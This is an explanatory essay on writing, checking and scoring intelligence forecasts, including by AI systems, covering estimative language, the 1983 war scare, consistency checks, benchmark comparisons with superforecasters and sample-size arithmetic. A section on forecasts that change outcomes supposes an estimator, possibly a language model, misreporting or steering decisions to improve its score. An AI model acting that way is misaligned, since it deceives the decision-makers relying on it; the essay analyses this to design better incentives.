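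Asking about several dates shows when the estimator thinks an attack is most likely. If the answers are 5% by the end of March, 12% by the end of June and 20% by the end of December, the estimator is giving a 7% chance of an attack in the second quarter, 8% in the second half of the year, and 80% of none that year. A question about "the next few years" can't be broken down this way because it sets no dates.

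The capability question has a weakness that careful wording can't remove. If the brigades arrive on time, we know the neighbor can move them, but a late arrival doesn't show that it can't, because the commanders may have had no reason to hurry.

Questions about intentions are even harder to check. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*, a classic CIA essay, describes a foreign airfield where the parked aircraft make it almost certain that the field is military, but the owners may not yet have decided whether to lengthen the runway. Question writers usually ask instead about an observable sign of the intention, such as the call-up of reservists.

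Replacing a question about a country's intentions with one about an observable sign loses some information. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the neighbor has decided on war. If it has, there is a 90% chance that it will call up reservists by March; if it has not, there is a 15% chance that it will call them up anyway as a bluff. The chance of a call-up is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 30%, which a careless reader could mistake for the chance of war. If the call-up happens, the chance that the neighbor has decided on war rises to 0.18/0.30, or 60%. Even if the call-up was forecast well, there is still a 40% chance that it is a bluff. An adversary who knows which sign its rivals watch can also stage it or avoid it, so it is safer to ask about several signs, preferably ones that are hard to fake.

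### Why numbers replaced words

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility." The head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped approve the estimate, what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the planner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

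Kent and a colleague assigned ranges of probability to five phrases, but gave up hope of making their scale official. The United States now has an official scale, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who express a likelihood must use the scale's terms. The table lists them beside Kent's.

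| Directive 203 | Permitted alternative | Probability | Kent's nearest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | Almost certainly not, 2–12% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | None |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | Probably not, 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | Chances about even, 40–60% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | Probable, 63–87% |
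| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | None (Kent counted "highly probable" as almost certain) |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain, 87–99% |

A 90% chance was "almost certain" for Kent but is only "very likely" under the directive, so anyone comparing old estimates with new ones needs both scales. The directive's terms also cover wide ranges. "Likely" can mean 56% or 79%, so a minister who would mobilize at 70% can't tell whether the estimate meets that threshold.

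Even so, a shared scale prevents most of the harm from misreading. If the analyst's figure is right, reading 65% as 20% adds about 0.20 to the expected Brier score. If a reader who knows the scale takes "likely" to mean the midpoint of its range, 67.5%, when the analyst meant 80%, the error adds less than 0.02. Without a scale, some words are safer than others. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

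Many analysts have resisted expressing odds as numbers. Kent called these colleagues "poets", who thought that precise odds gave a false impression of exactness. According to a CIA history, the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, complains that analysts seldom consult Directive 203's scale because their best work is often a quick email or phone call.

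An AI model can attach a percentage to any forecast, and the danger is that it will do so even when the evidence doesn't support one. Yuan and colleagues instruct their model to give a number between 0 and 1, with no option to decline. Kent wanted analysts to be free to call something "possible", without odds, when the evidence supported nothing more, so that readers would know to make contingency plans. ODNI likewise separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the evidence, and bars analysts from putting both in one sentence. A model's 50% might reflect strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all, so a well-written question includes a separate part about the evidence.

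### Several explanations instead of one

A precise number can still answer too narrow a question. In November 1983, during a NATO nuclear exercise called Able Archer, the Soviet Union put air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert, a step that US intelligence had previously seen only in real crises. Two US estimates, in May and August 1984, dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda and expressed a strong belief that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict.

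After reviewing hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) that the Soviet fear of war had probably been real. Its main criticism was that analysts had settled on one conclusion and explained away the facts that did not fit, although they knew little about how the Kremlin made decisions. The board traced this to what an earlier review panel had called an addiction to "single-outcome forecasting". It warned that analysts who look for one strong conclusion tend to underestimate change and to assume that adversaries think as they do.

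The board wanted estimates on the most serious matters to set out each major explanation in full. For the war scare it suggested three. Soviet leaders might have been using propaganda to slow the US military build-up, exaggerating the threat because of a power struggle and a weak economy at home, or really afraid of a US nuclear first strike. The estimate would give each explanation a rough probability, such as "two to one", and assess the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it.

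To see why the second weight matters, suppose the three explanations have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and wrongly rejecting them would cause 1, 2 and 20 units of harm. These invented numbers give expected harms of 0.5, 0.6 and 4. The least likely explanation deserves the most attention, because a government that ignored a real Soviet fear might hold a provocative exercise and set off the war it was trying to deter. An estimate that reported only the most likely explanation would omit this risk, even if its 50% was well calibrated.

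The board had the benefit of hindsight, including reports from defectors, and it did not claim that its judgment was final. The chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which oversees such estimates, wrote in 1989 that the failing "was not grave". But the criticism of method does not depend on who was right about the Kremlin. The board accepted that an analyst in 1984 could reasonably have thought propaganda or a power struggle more likely. The method has a drawback, since almost any estimate can include a frightening scenario, and a government that prepared for all of them would exhaust itself.

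Explanations can also be turned into checkable questions. The August 1984 estimate attributed the appearance of high-level Warsaw Pact command posts to a one-time exercise. This implied a forecast that the posts would close when the exercise ended, but they stayed in operation long afterward. If the estimate had included the question "Will the posts still be operating three months after the exercise?", the answer would have forced someone to reconsider the explanation. The earlier review panel had similarly recommended that every estimate list future developments that would change its conclusions.

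A decision-maker can ask an AI system for the same things: the main explanations, a probability for each, and the signs that would change those probabilities. The board thought estimates would improve in this way only if policymakers insisted.

### Asking again in other words

If exactly one of the three explanations is true, their probabilities must add up to 100%. Rules like this let a decision-maker catch errors before any outcome is known. Suppose a system puts the chance of an attack by June at 30% and, in a separate conversation, the chance of an attack by December at 25%. Any attack by June is also an attack by December, so the second figure should not be lower than the first.

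A bettor could exploit the mistake for a guaranteed profit. At the system's own prices, the bettor sells it a 30-cent ticket that pays a dollar if an attack comes by June, and buys from it a 25-cent ticket that pays a dollar if an attack comes by December. The bettor starts 5 cents ahead. If an attack comes by June, the two payments cancel out. If it comes later in the year, the bettor gains another dollar. If there is no attack, neither ticket pays.

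The contradiction proves that at least one figure is wrong but does not show which. Replacing both with their average, 27.5%, would satisfy the rule, but it would also imply that an attack between July and December is impossible, which nobody believes. Yuan and colleagues make the general point that such repairs can spoil a correct forecast. It is better to read the reasoning behind both figures and find where it differs.

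Other checks work the same way. The chance of an attack and the chance of no attack should add up to 100%, and a reworded question should get the same answer. The chance that the neighbor decides to attack, multiplied by the chance that it attacks if it has decided to, should equal the chance that it does both.

These checks work better on models than on people, because a human analyst remembers the first answer and will match the second to it, while a model in a fresh conversation usually has no record of what it said. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on sets of related forecasting questions. In separate conversations, the models broke the rules of probability in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, and to one case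 in 30 for a newer, smaller model. This effect may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models, since its scores compare the possible outcomes of a single event. To catch inconsistencies, the minister's staff should use separate conversations, with any memory feature switched off.

Asking a model the same question in several forms costs very little. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) sent 3,360 requests to a commercial model called Jev for less than eight cents. Their questions were about the meaning of short texts, not future events. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation should have added up to 100%, but the totals were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues also repeated every question word for word and found that the inconsistency was about five times what random variation would produce. An office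 should also repeat its questions verbatim before treating a small discrepancy as a contradiction. Its rewordings should not hint at the answer it hopes for, because that would test whether the model's answer changes with what the asker seems to want.

Forecasting systems can be much less consistent than Jev. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, with access to web search. The probabilities it gave an event and its opposite missed a total of 100% by about 22 points, on a measure that gives large misses extra weight. For sets of three or more exclusive outcomes, the miss was about 47 points, so the advisory board's three scenarios would be a demanding test. People have a similar weakness. According to "support theory", a psychological theory described by Li and colleagues, people who judge three or more exclusive possibilities will give them more than 100% in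 total.

### Why consistent forecasts can still be wrong

A system's forecasts can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong. For example, it might give a 5% chance of an attack by June, 8% by December and 92% for no attack this year, and then the attack comes in May. The two US estimates of 1984 were also consistent, agreeing almost word for word.

Consistency is nevertheless some evidence of skill. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to a range of models and compared the results with the models' Brier scores. Overall, more consistent models forecast better, but some checks tracked accuracy much more closely than others. On questions from forecasting websites, violations of the rule for multiplying probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. Violations of the negation rule had a correlation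 of 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles, where models that broke the rule more tended to forecast slightly better. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few models, and that part of the correlation arises because stronger models are better at both consistency and forecasting.

A forecaster can pass the negation and rewording checks perfectly by answering 50% to every question, which tells decision-makers nothing useful. Forcing a forecaster to be consistent also does not make it accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions, the answers became more consistent on the targeted rules but not reliably more accurate.

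Yuan and colleagues found that simply prompting a model to reconcile related forecasts made them perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate. Their own method, which trains a small model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts together, removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement in accuracy shrank to 2.7%, which suggests that a contradiction is most useful as a sign that the reasoning behind the forecasts needs another look.

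Consistency checks may also become less informative as models improve. Training on forecasting outcomes reduces contradictions even when developers don't aim for consistency, according to research reviewed in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). Once every system passes, the checks will no longer help anyone choose between them. For events years away, however, there may be few other ways to judge a forecast. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from questions that will not be settled until 2028.

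### Forecasts that change the outcome

As Brenner objected, a government that acts on a forecast can change the outcome. A warning may prompt the minister to reinforce the border, which can prevent an attack, or provoke one if the neighbor mistakes the reinforcements for an invasion force.

Suppose the minister mobilizes whenever the forecast probability of an attack is above 50%. Mobilizing deters the neighbor in the first case below and provokes the neighbor in the second.

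| Effect of mobilizing | Chance of attack if the minister mobilizes | Chance of attack if not | Forecasts that turn out to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 10% | 80% | None |
| Provocation | 95% | 20% | Both 95% and 20% |

In the deterrence case, no single forecast can be accurate. A forecast of 80% leads to mobilization, which lowers the true chance to 10%, while a forecast of 10% leaves the border undefended and raises the true chance to 80%. The 80% forecast is the useful one, but it will usually score very badly because the mobilization it prompts tends to prevent the event.

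The provocation case is more dangerous. A forecast of either 20% or 95% would be accurate once announced. An accurate forecast has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better, which is 0.16 at 20% and 0.05 at 95%. An estimator that cared only about its score would therefore announce 95%, making war far more likely. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains that every scoring rule that normally rewards honesty has this flaw, because accurate forecasts score better when the outcome is nearly certain.

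Something like the provocation case seems to have happened in the early 1980s. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected to Britain, described how Moscow ordered its London station to look for signs of a US surprise attack, and how the station's reports then reinforced Moscow's fears. A Soviet computer model from the same period may have added to the alarm. An American general who learned of the Soviet alert during Able Archer recommended not raising US readiness. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called this decision fortunate but ill-informed.

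### Forecasts conditional on one's own action

The remedy is to ask two questions: "If we mobilize by February 1, how likely is an attack by June 30?" and "If we do not, how likely is it?" In the deterrence case, the answers are 10% and 80%. Both are accurate, and the minister can compare them to see how much mobilizing would reduce the risk of an attack.

An estimator asked how likely an attack is "if we mobilize" may assume that the government would mobilize only after receiving alarming secret intelligence, and so give a high probability even if mobilizing deters attacks. The question should specify that the government decides now, based on the information already supplied.

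Scoring is the harder problem. If the minister mobilizes, nobody will learn what would have happened otherwise. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, points out that no outcome can test the forecasts for the rejected actions. An estimator can exploit this.

Hudson gives an example from Othman and Sandholm that also applies to the minister. Suppose the true chance of peace is 50% if the government negotiates and 25% if it mobilizes. An honest estimator reports both figures, the minister negotiates, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. A dishonest estimator reports 20% for negotiating and the true 25% for mobilizing. The minister then mobilizes, so the lie about negotiating is never scored, and the honest forecast for mobilizing earns a better expected score of 0.19. Othman and Sandholm proved the central result in 2010, that when one expert advises someone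 who always takes the best-looking action, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove the problem.

Economists have studied ways around this through decision markets, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines as a separate prediction market for each possible action, plus a rule for turning the forecasts into a decision. One solution is to leave some of the decision to chance. The minister might take the better-looking action with 95% probability and the other with 5%, then divide each score by the probability of the action taken. If the unlikely action were taken, the scores for its forecasts would be multiplied by twenty, so forecasters would no longer gain by lying about it. But this requires sometimes choosing the action with the worse forecast, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes, and no responsible cabinet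 would accept a 5% chance of starting a war it thought was a mistake.

The same work proposes forecasting an observable proxy instead, so that the scores do not depend on the decision. The minister could ask what next week's satellite images will show at the neighbor's fuel depots, and decide after seeing the images. This works only to the extent that the proxy reveals the consequences of each action, just as a call-up only partly reveals an intention.

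Another approach is to reward the adviser for the result of a recommendation. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) formalizes this as a score equal to the value of the recommended action. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, compares such recommendations with predictions. Hudson objects that the decision-maker would have to put a value on every outcome, which is often difficult, and that the probabilities are useful in themselves. A minister told only to "mobilize" does not learn whether the alternative was nearly as good.

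Hudson proposes having two or more forecasters compete, and scoring each by how much its forecast for the action taken beats the others'. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the minister toward a predictable outcome, because that makes the question easier for every competitor. The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson's experiments used a toy environment, so the method's value for real crises is unknown.

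It is also uncertain how far current language models have such motives. A model trained only on past events gained nothing by steering, since its answers could not change those events, but Hudson warns that it might still learn to steer once its forecasts can affect events. An office can start with simpler precautions, such as recording the conditional forecasts along with the action taken and scoring only those whose condition came true. It can also randomize some small decisions where either option is acceptable, such as which of two border sectors to photograph first, and check whether the forecasts for the less favored option prove accurate.

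## Checking the track record

Checkable questions build a track record only if someone scores the answers. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organizations do not score their forecasts, so they do not know how accurate those forecasts are or in which direction they tend to err.

### What scorekeeping revealed about people

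*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers two years of a tournament in which Tetlock and colleagues collected more than 150,000 forecasts from 743 people on 199 world events. Some people forecast better than others, and forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time. This consistency makes a track record worth consulting, because past accuracy that came only from luck would not help predict future accuracy. The better forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds. Training in probability helped, as did working in teams that discussed their reasons.

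The organizers put the top 2% of first-year forecasters into elite teams, and the best became known as superforecasters. Research cited by Hindustan Times found that superforecasters were as reliable 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead at telling which events would happen and which would not.

Those forecasters were volunteers answering questions written to be scored. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied a situation closer to a minister's by scoring 1,514 forecasts from real Canadian intelligence reports. The magazine Policy Options gives an example of the analysts' work, a forecast that two countries were "very unlikely" (1 in 10) to decide on an offensive war in the next six months. The forecasts' calibration and discrimination were both very good, and senior analysts showed better discrimination than junior ones.

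Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the study but worried about comparing its results with the poorer ones in earlier research, because a unit that mostly forecasts peace between peaceful countries will get an excellent score. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) tested whether easy questions explained the good results, using a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, and found no support for that explanation. The key judgments, which leaders are most likely to read, were as accurate as the rest.

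The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, meaning their probabilities were too close to 50%. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that analysts learn in training to avoid overconfidence but hear almost nothing about underconfidence, so pressure to be accountable may simply make them hedge. A minister who would mobilize at 80% may then never see a forecast that high, even when the evidence justifies it.

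Few offices keep scores, perhaps partly because many forecasts are hard to score. In the Canadian data, researchers could convert the wording of only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts into a probability, so they could not score the other 44%. Someone also has to read old reports, pick out the forecasts and establish what happened, and managers probably see little to gain from work that could embarrass them.

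### Where AI systems stand

ForecastBench issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual, come from data series, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reported that the gap was 0.017 by January 2026 and projected that it would close in November.

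The gap probably closed sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the start-up Cassi, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the superforecasters' favor 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove equality, because with little data almost any two forecasters are statistically indistinguishable. The institute describes them as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

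On September 5, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. One man in Texas built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and luck can greatly affect the results of a single season.

FutureEval, also run by the forecasting site Metaculus, is a stricter test. Ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answer the same live questions, and neither side sees the other's forecasts. To avoid rewarding luck, Metaculus picks the bots by their results on separate questions. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability they gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. The last column of the table shows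 what each score would mean if the professionals had given the actual outcome a 70% probability.

| Season | Bots' average score | Clear win for the professionals? | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 57.3% |
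| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 69.8% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. Its p-value is 0.935, so two equally good teams would usually finish further apart than this. The p-value also implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could have a modest advantage. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

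Opinions have changed as quickly as the scores. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a May 2026 review of Metaculus's own analyses, reported that professionals still won every comparison, mostly by wide margins. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best human forecasters, after writing a year earlier that they could not compete. De Neufville has since begun working with a company that sells AI forecasts.

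### The dispute over ForecastBench

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the July announcement in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered once, largely alone and with little updating. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. The AI systems kept improving after the human scores were collected.

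No current system answered the same questions as those superforecasters, so the institute has to adjust scores for question difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the method, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the raw Brier score and adds back the average difficulty. A forecaster who scores 0.25 on a question with a difficulty of 0.30, when the average is 0.08, gets an adjusted score of 0.03. The fairness of the comparison depends on how accurate the difficulty estimates are.

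The comparison also favors the humans in one way, because the human figure is the median of 39 superforecasters, and a crowd's median usually beats its typical member. A reader raised this objection when the Forecasting Research Institute published its October comparison. Much of the complaint about a frozen baseline doesn't apply to FutureEval, where professional forecasters answer this year's questions and can discuss them. Those professionals no longer have a clear lead over AI. The institute acknowledged in July that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment expects the results of a single new round to become outdated too, and would prefer a continuing contest on questions from real decision-makers.

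A second objection is that entrants can answer the tournament's market questions without any insight, by copying the market price they are shown from ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues reported in October 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The benchmark's index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so answering 50% to every question scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that submitting the displayed price unchanged would score about 70.9. Three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than that, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6.

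Dominus also compared 527 forecasters with the market price on the day forecasts were due. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to being significantly better, and each would have been without the correction.

So copying the market price explains many respectable scores, but it can't easily explain Cassi's. The superforecasters had the price too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Cassi's system also has to judge when to defer to the market, which takes skill. It makes its own forecast first, then reviews it if the market strongly disagrees, a step that improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. But a minister asking about a secret troop movement will have no market price to provide. Without a price, ForecastBench's own simple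 models scored 51.5, barely better than always forecasting 50%. Those models also had no access to news, so a full forecasting system would probably do better.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times comparison of an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI matched the market, often by relying on market trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters gave it a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score for that decision by only 0.0064, so the company needs many such decisions to support its case.

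### How many forecasts a fair test needs

If an adviser gives ten events a 90% chance and three of them don't happen, it is too early to dismiss the adviser. Someone whose 90% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will still have at least three misses in ten 7% of the time, so an office with fifteen such advisers should expect about one to have a record this bad. An overconfident adviser, whose "90%" events happen only 70% of the time, will have at least three misses 62% of the time and two or fewer the other 38%.

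A hundred forecasts are enough to tell the two advisers apart reliably. The calibrated adviser has about a 2% chance of 17 or more misses, while the overconfident one is almost certain to have that many.

Telling two good forecasters apart takes more data. If both answer the same questions, one can subtract one's squared error from the other's on each question and average the differences. The number of questions needed is about

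*n* = 7.85 × (*s*/*d*)²,

where *d* is the true gap in Brier scores and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For the 0.017 gap of January 2026 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the answer is 611 questions. At one question a week, a minister would need almost twelve years. A gap half as large would take four times as many questions.

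The result depends heavily on how much the forecasters disagree. Dominus's figures comparing superforecasters with the market imply a standard deviation of only about 0.065, partly because half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. With that standard deviation, 115 questions would be enough to detect a gap of 0.017. ForecastBench had only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters, so their lead over the market has a margin of error of about 0.017. Cassi's advantage over the superforecasters on those scores was less than 0.005.

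FutureEval's near-ties would be even harder to settle. The margin of error on 99 shared questions in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* implies a standard deviation of about 18 points, so confirming a true lead of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions. A lead that small would hardly matter to a minister, so failing to detect it is no great loss. New contests face the same problem, and *Foresight Arena* (2026) acknowledges that its 50-round evaluation has only marginal statistical power.

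Comparing two forecasters takes far fewer questions when both answer the same ones, because differences in difficulty no longer affect the comparison. With separate sets, detecting the 0.017 gap would take about 2,200 questions per forecaster, assuming each forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares pairs of models on shared questions, drawn from a sample of 3,000 resolved prediction-market questions.

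These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same crisis are not. If war breaks out, forecasts about the border, the currency and the embassy may fail together. If 600 questions fall into groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.3 between the results within each group, they give the office only as much information as about 90 independent questions.

A forecasting score means little without the base rate of the events being forecast. A Brier score of 0.09 is excellent for events that happen half the time, but when events happen 10% of the time, anyone can get that score by always forecasting 10%.

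### How a good record can mislead

The most serious problem with many AI records is leakage of later information into the forecasts. Instead of waiting for new events to resolve, a developer can run a backtest, which asks the system about past events while trying to withhold later information. But the model may have learned the outcome in training, or its search tool may return an article with the wrong date. Telling the model to ignore later information doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which the Brier scores of models told to ignore such information differed by 52% from those of models that had never learned it.

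A small amount of leakage can reverse a close result. In one backtest, Alur and colleagues reported a score of 0.108 for their system and 0.111 for the median superforecaster, where lower is better. They found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If leaks had revealed the outcomes of just 3% of the questions, and the system would otherwise have scored 0.11 on those, its average would have fallen by 0.0033, which is more than its lead over the superforecasters. The leaks may have had a smaller effect, but a backtest cannot establish which forecaster is better when the scores are this close. The group also tested the system on 64 live market questions, too few to distinguish its performance from the market's.

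Backtests are still useful for development. Several systems that did well in carefully controlled backtests went on to do well in live contests. For a decision-maker, though, a smaller live record is better evidence than a large backtest that the seller designed.

Selection can make a record misleading even when every forecast in it is honest. A seller might test twenty equally good versions of a system on 100 live questions and advertise only the one with the best score. If each version's average has a standard error of 0.015 and their errors are independent, the winner will look about 0.028 better than it is. That difference is larger than the gap between superforecasters and the best models in January. Versions of one system would make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect. Still, a buyer should ask how many versions the seller tried and then test the winner on new questions.

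The forecast horizon also matters. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that resolved ForecastBench questions lean toward the shortest horizons because the long-range ones are still open. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, though good AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this rigorously.

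An AI system's skill on one form of question may also not carry over to another. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, the kind a minister asks when comparing "if we mobilize" with "if we do not". Astral Codex Ten reports that systems from about a year ago did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and that experts still rated AI below top superforecasters on them in November 2026. A good score on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a system's conditional forecasts are reliable.

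Some subjects seem hard to predict even for good forecasters. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so within months. One miss is weak evidence of a flaw, since 5% events do happen. But forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, so they may share a mistaken assumption about it. A good average score on other subjects would not reveal that mistake.

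The contests above also use questions whose answers become public, usually with plenty of published evidence. An adversary's war plans are secret, and the adversary may be planting false signs. The Canadian analysts earned their record on real intelligence questions. An AI system that has matched superforecasters on gasoline prices and elections does not yet have such a record, and an agency would have to test it on its own classified questions to find out whether it can earn one.

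### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A forecaster can be well calibrated just by repeating a known base rate, as long as the rate does not change. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can come as close as desired to perfect calibration in the long run, whatever happens.

The method uses only the forecaster's past errors and some randomness. In a simple version, the forecaster gives only multiples of 10%. Suppose that, after many questions, two more events have happened among the 30% forecasts than those forecasts implied, and one fewer among the 40% forecasts. The forecaster then answers the next question without reading it, saying 30% with a probability of one third and 40% with a probability of two thirds.

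If the event happens, a forecast of 30% increases the existing error at that level, and a forecast of 40% reduces the error at that one. If it doesn't happen, the effects reverse. With these weights, the expected increase and decrease almost cancel either way, because one third of two equals two thirds of one. The forecaster can always find a level with no error or a neighboring pair like this one, because events can't happen less than 0% or more than 100% of the time. Over thousands of questions, the errors become small compared with the number of forecasts at each level.

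The proof requires randomness. If an opponent could predict each forecast, they could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise. The forecasts would then be badly calibrated forever.

A vendor is unlikely to use this trick deliberately, and it only works over a long run of forecasts. But the theorem shows that a seller's good calibration chart could come from a system with no insight into any particular case. A more elaborate test of a single forecaster doesn't fully solve the problem. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that, for a broad class of tests, an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that someone who knew the true probabilities would almost certainly pass.

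Tests that compare forecasters are harder to fool than tests of a single forecaster. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved that when one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, unless their forecasts are nearly the same.

Two forecasters can be compared by how much probability each gave to what actually happened. For example, one might correctly give some events 80% and others 20%, while the other says 50% each time. When the more likely outcome occurs, the first gave it 1.6 times as much probability as the second (80/50). When the less likely outcome occurs, the ratio is 0.4 (20/50). In a typical run of 20 questions, the more likely outcome occurs 16 times, and multiplying the ratios favors the first forecaster by about 47 to 1. The second forecaster can't use past errors to close that gap,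 because those errors carry no information about which events will happen. FutureEval's head-to-head score is based on the logarithm of this ratio.

A forecaster that beats another may still be poor, so an office should include the base rate in the comparison, along with its own analysts' forecasts and any available market price.

### What is different about testing a machine

Testing an AI forecaster on hundreds of questions is much cheaper than testing a panel of people. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, so the 611 questions in the earlier example would cost over $6 million. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the highest-ranked bots in a fall 2025 contest spent about $1.40 per question, or about $855 for the same test. An office could ask a bot 25 short-term questions a week and reach 611 in about six months.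 The main constraint would then be writing good questions and resolving them.

With that much data, an office can also correct the system's probabilities. The usual method, Platt scaling, raises the odds to a power, as many developers do to correct for excessive caution, and multiplies them by a constant. If a system overestimates the chance of war, the fitted correction might halve its odds. A forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, would then become 67%, or 2 to 1.

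Metaculus found that this correction improved bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. That is about as large as the gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems in January 2026, though the question sets were different. Cassi doesn't use a correction because it found current models already well calibrated. The correction cannot improve discrimination, because it leaves the forecasts in the same order. An office should fit the correction on one set of questions and check it on another, and should not assume that a correction learned from elections works for wars. The same method could help with underconfident human analysts, but no one has collected enough of their forecasts.

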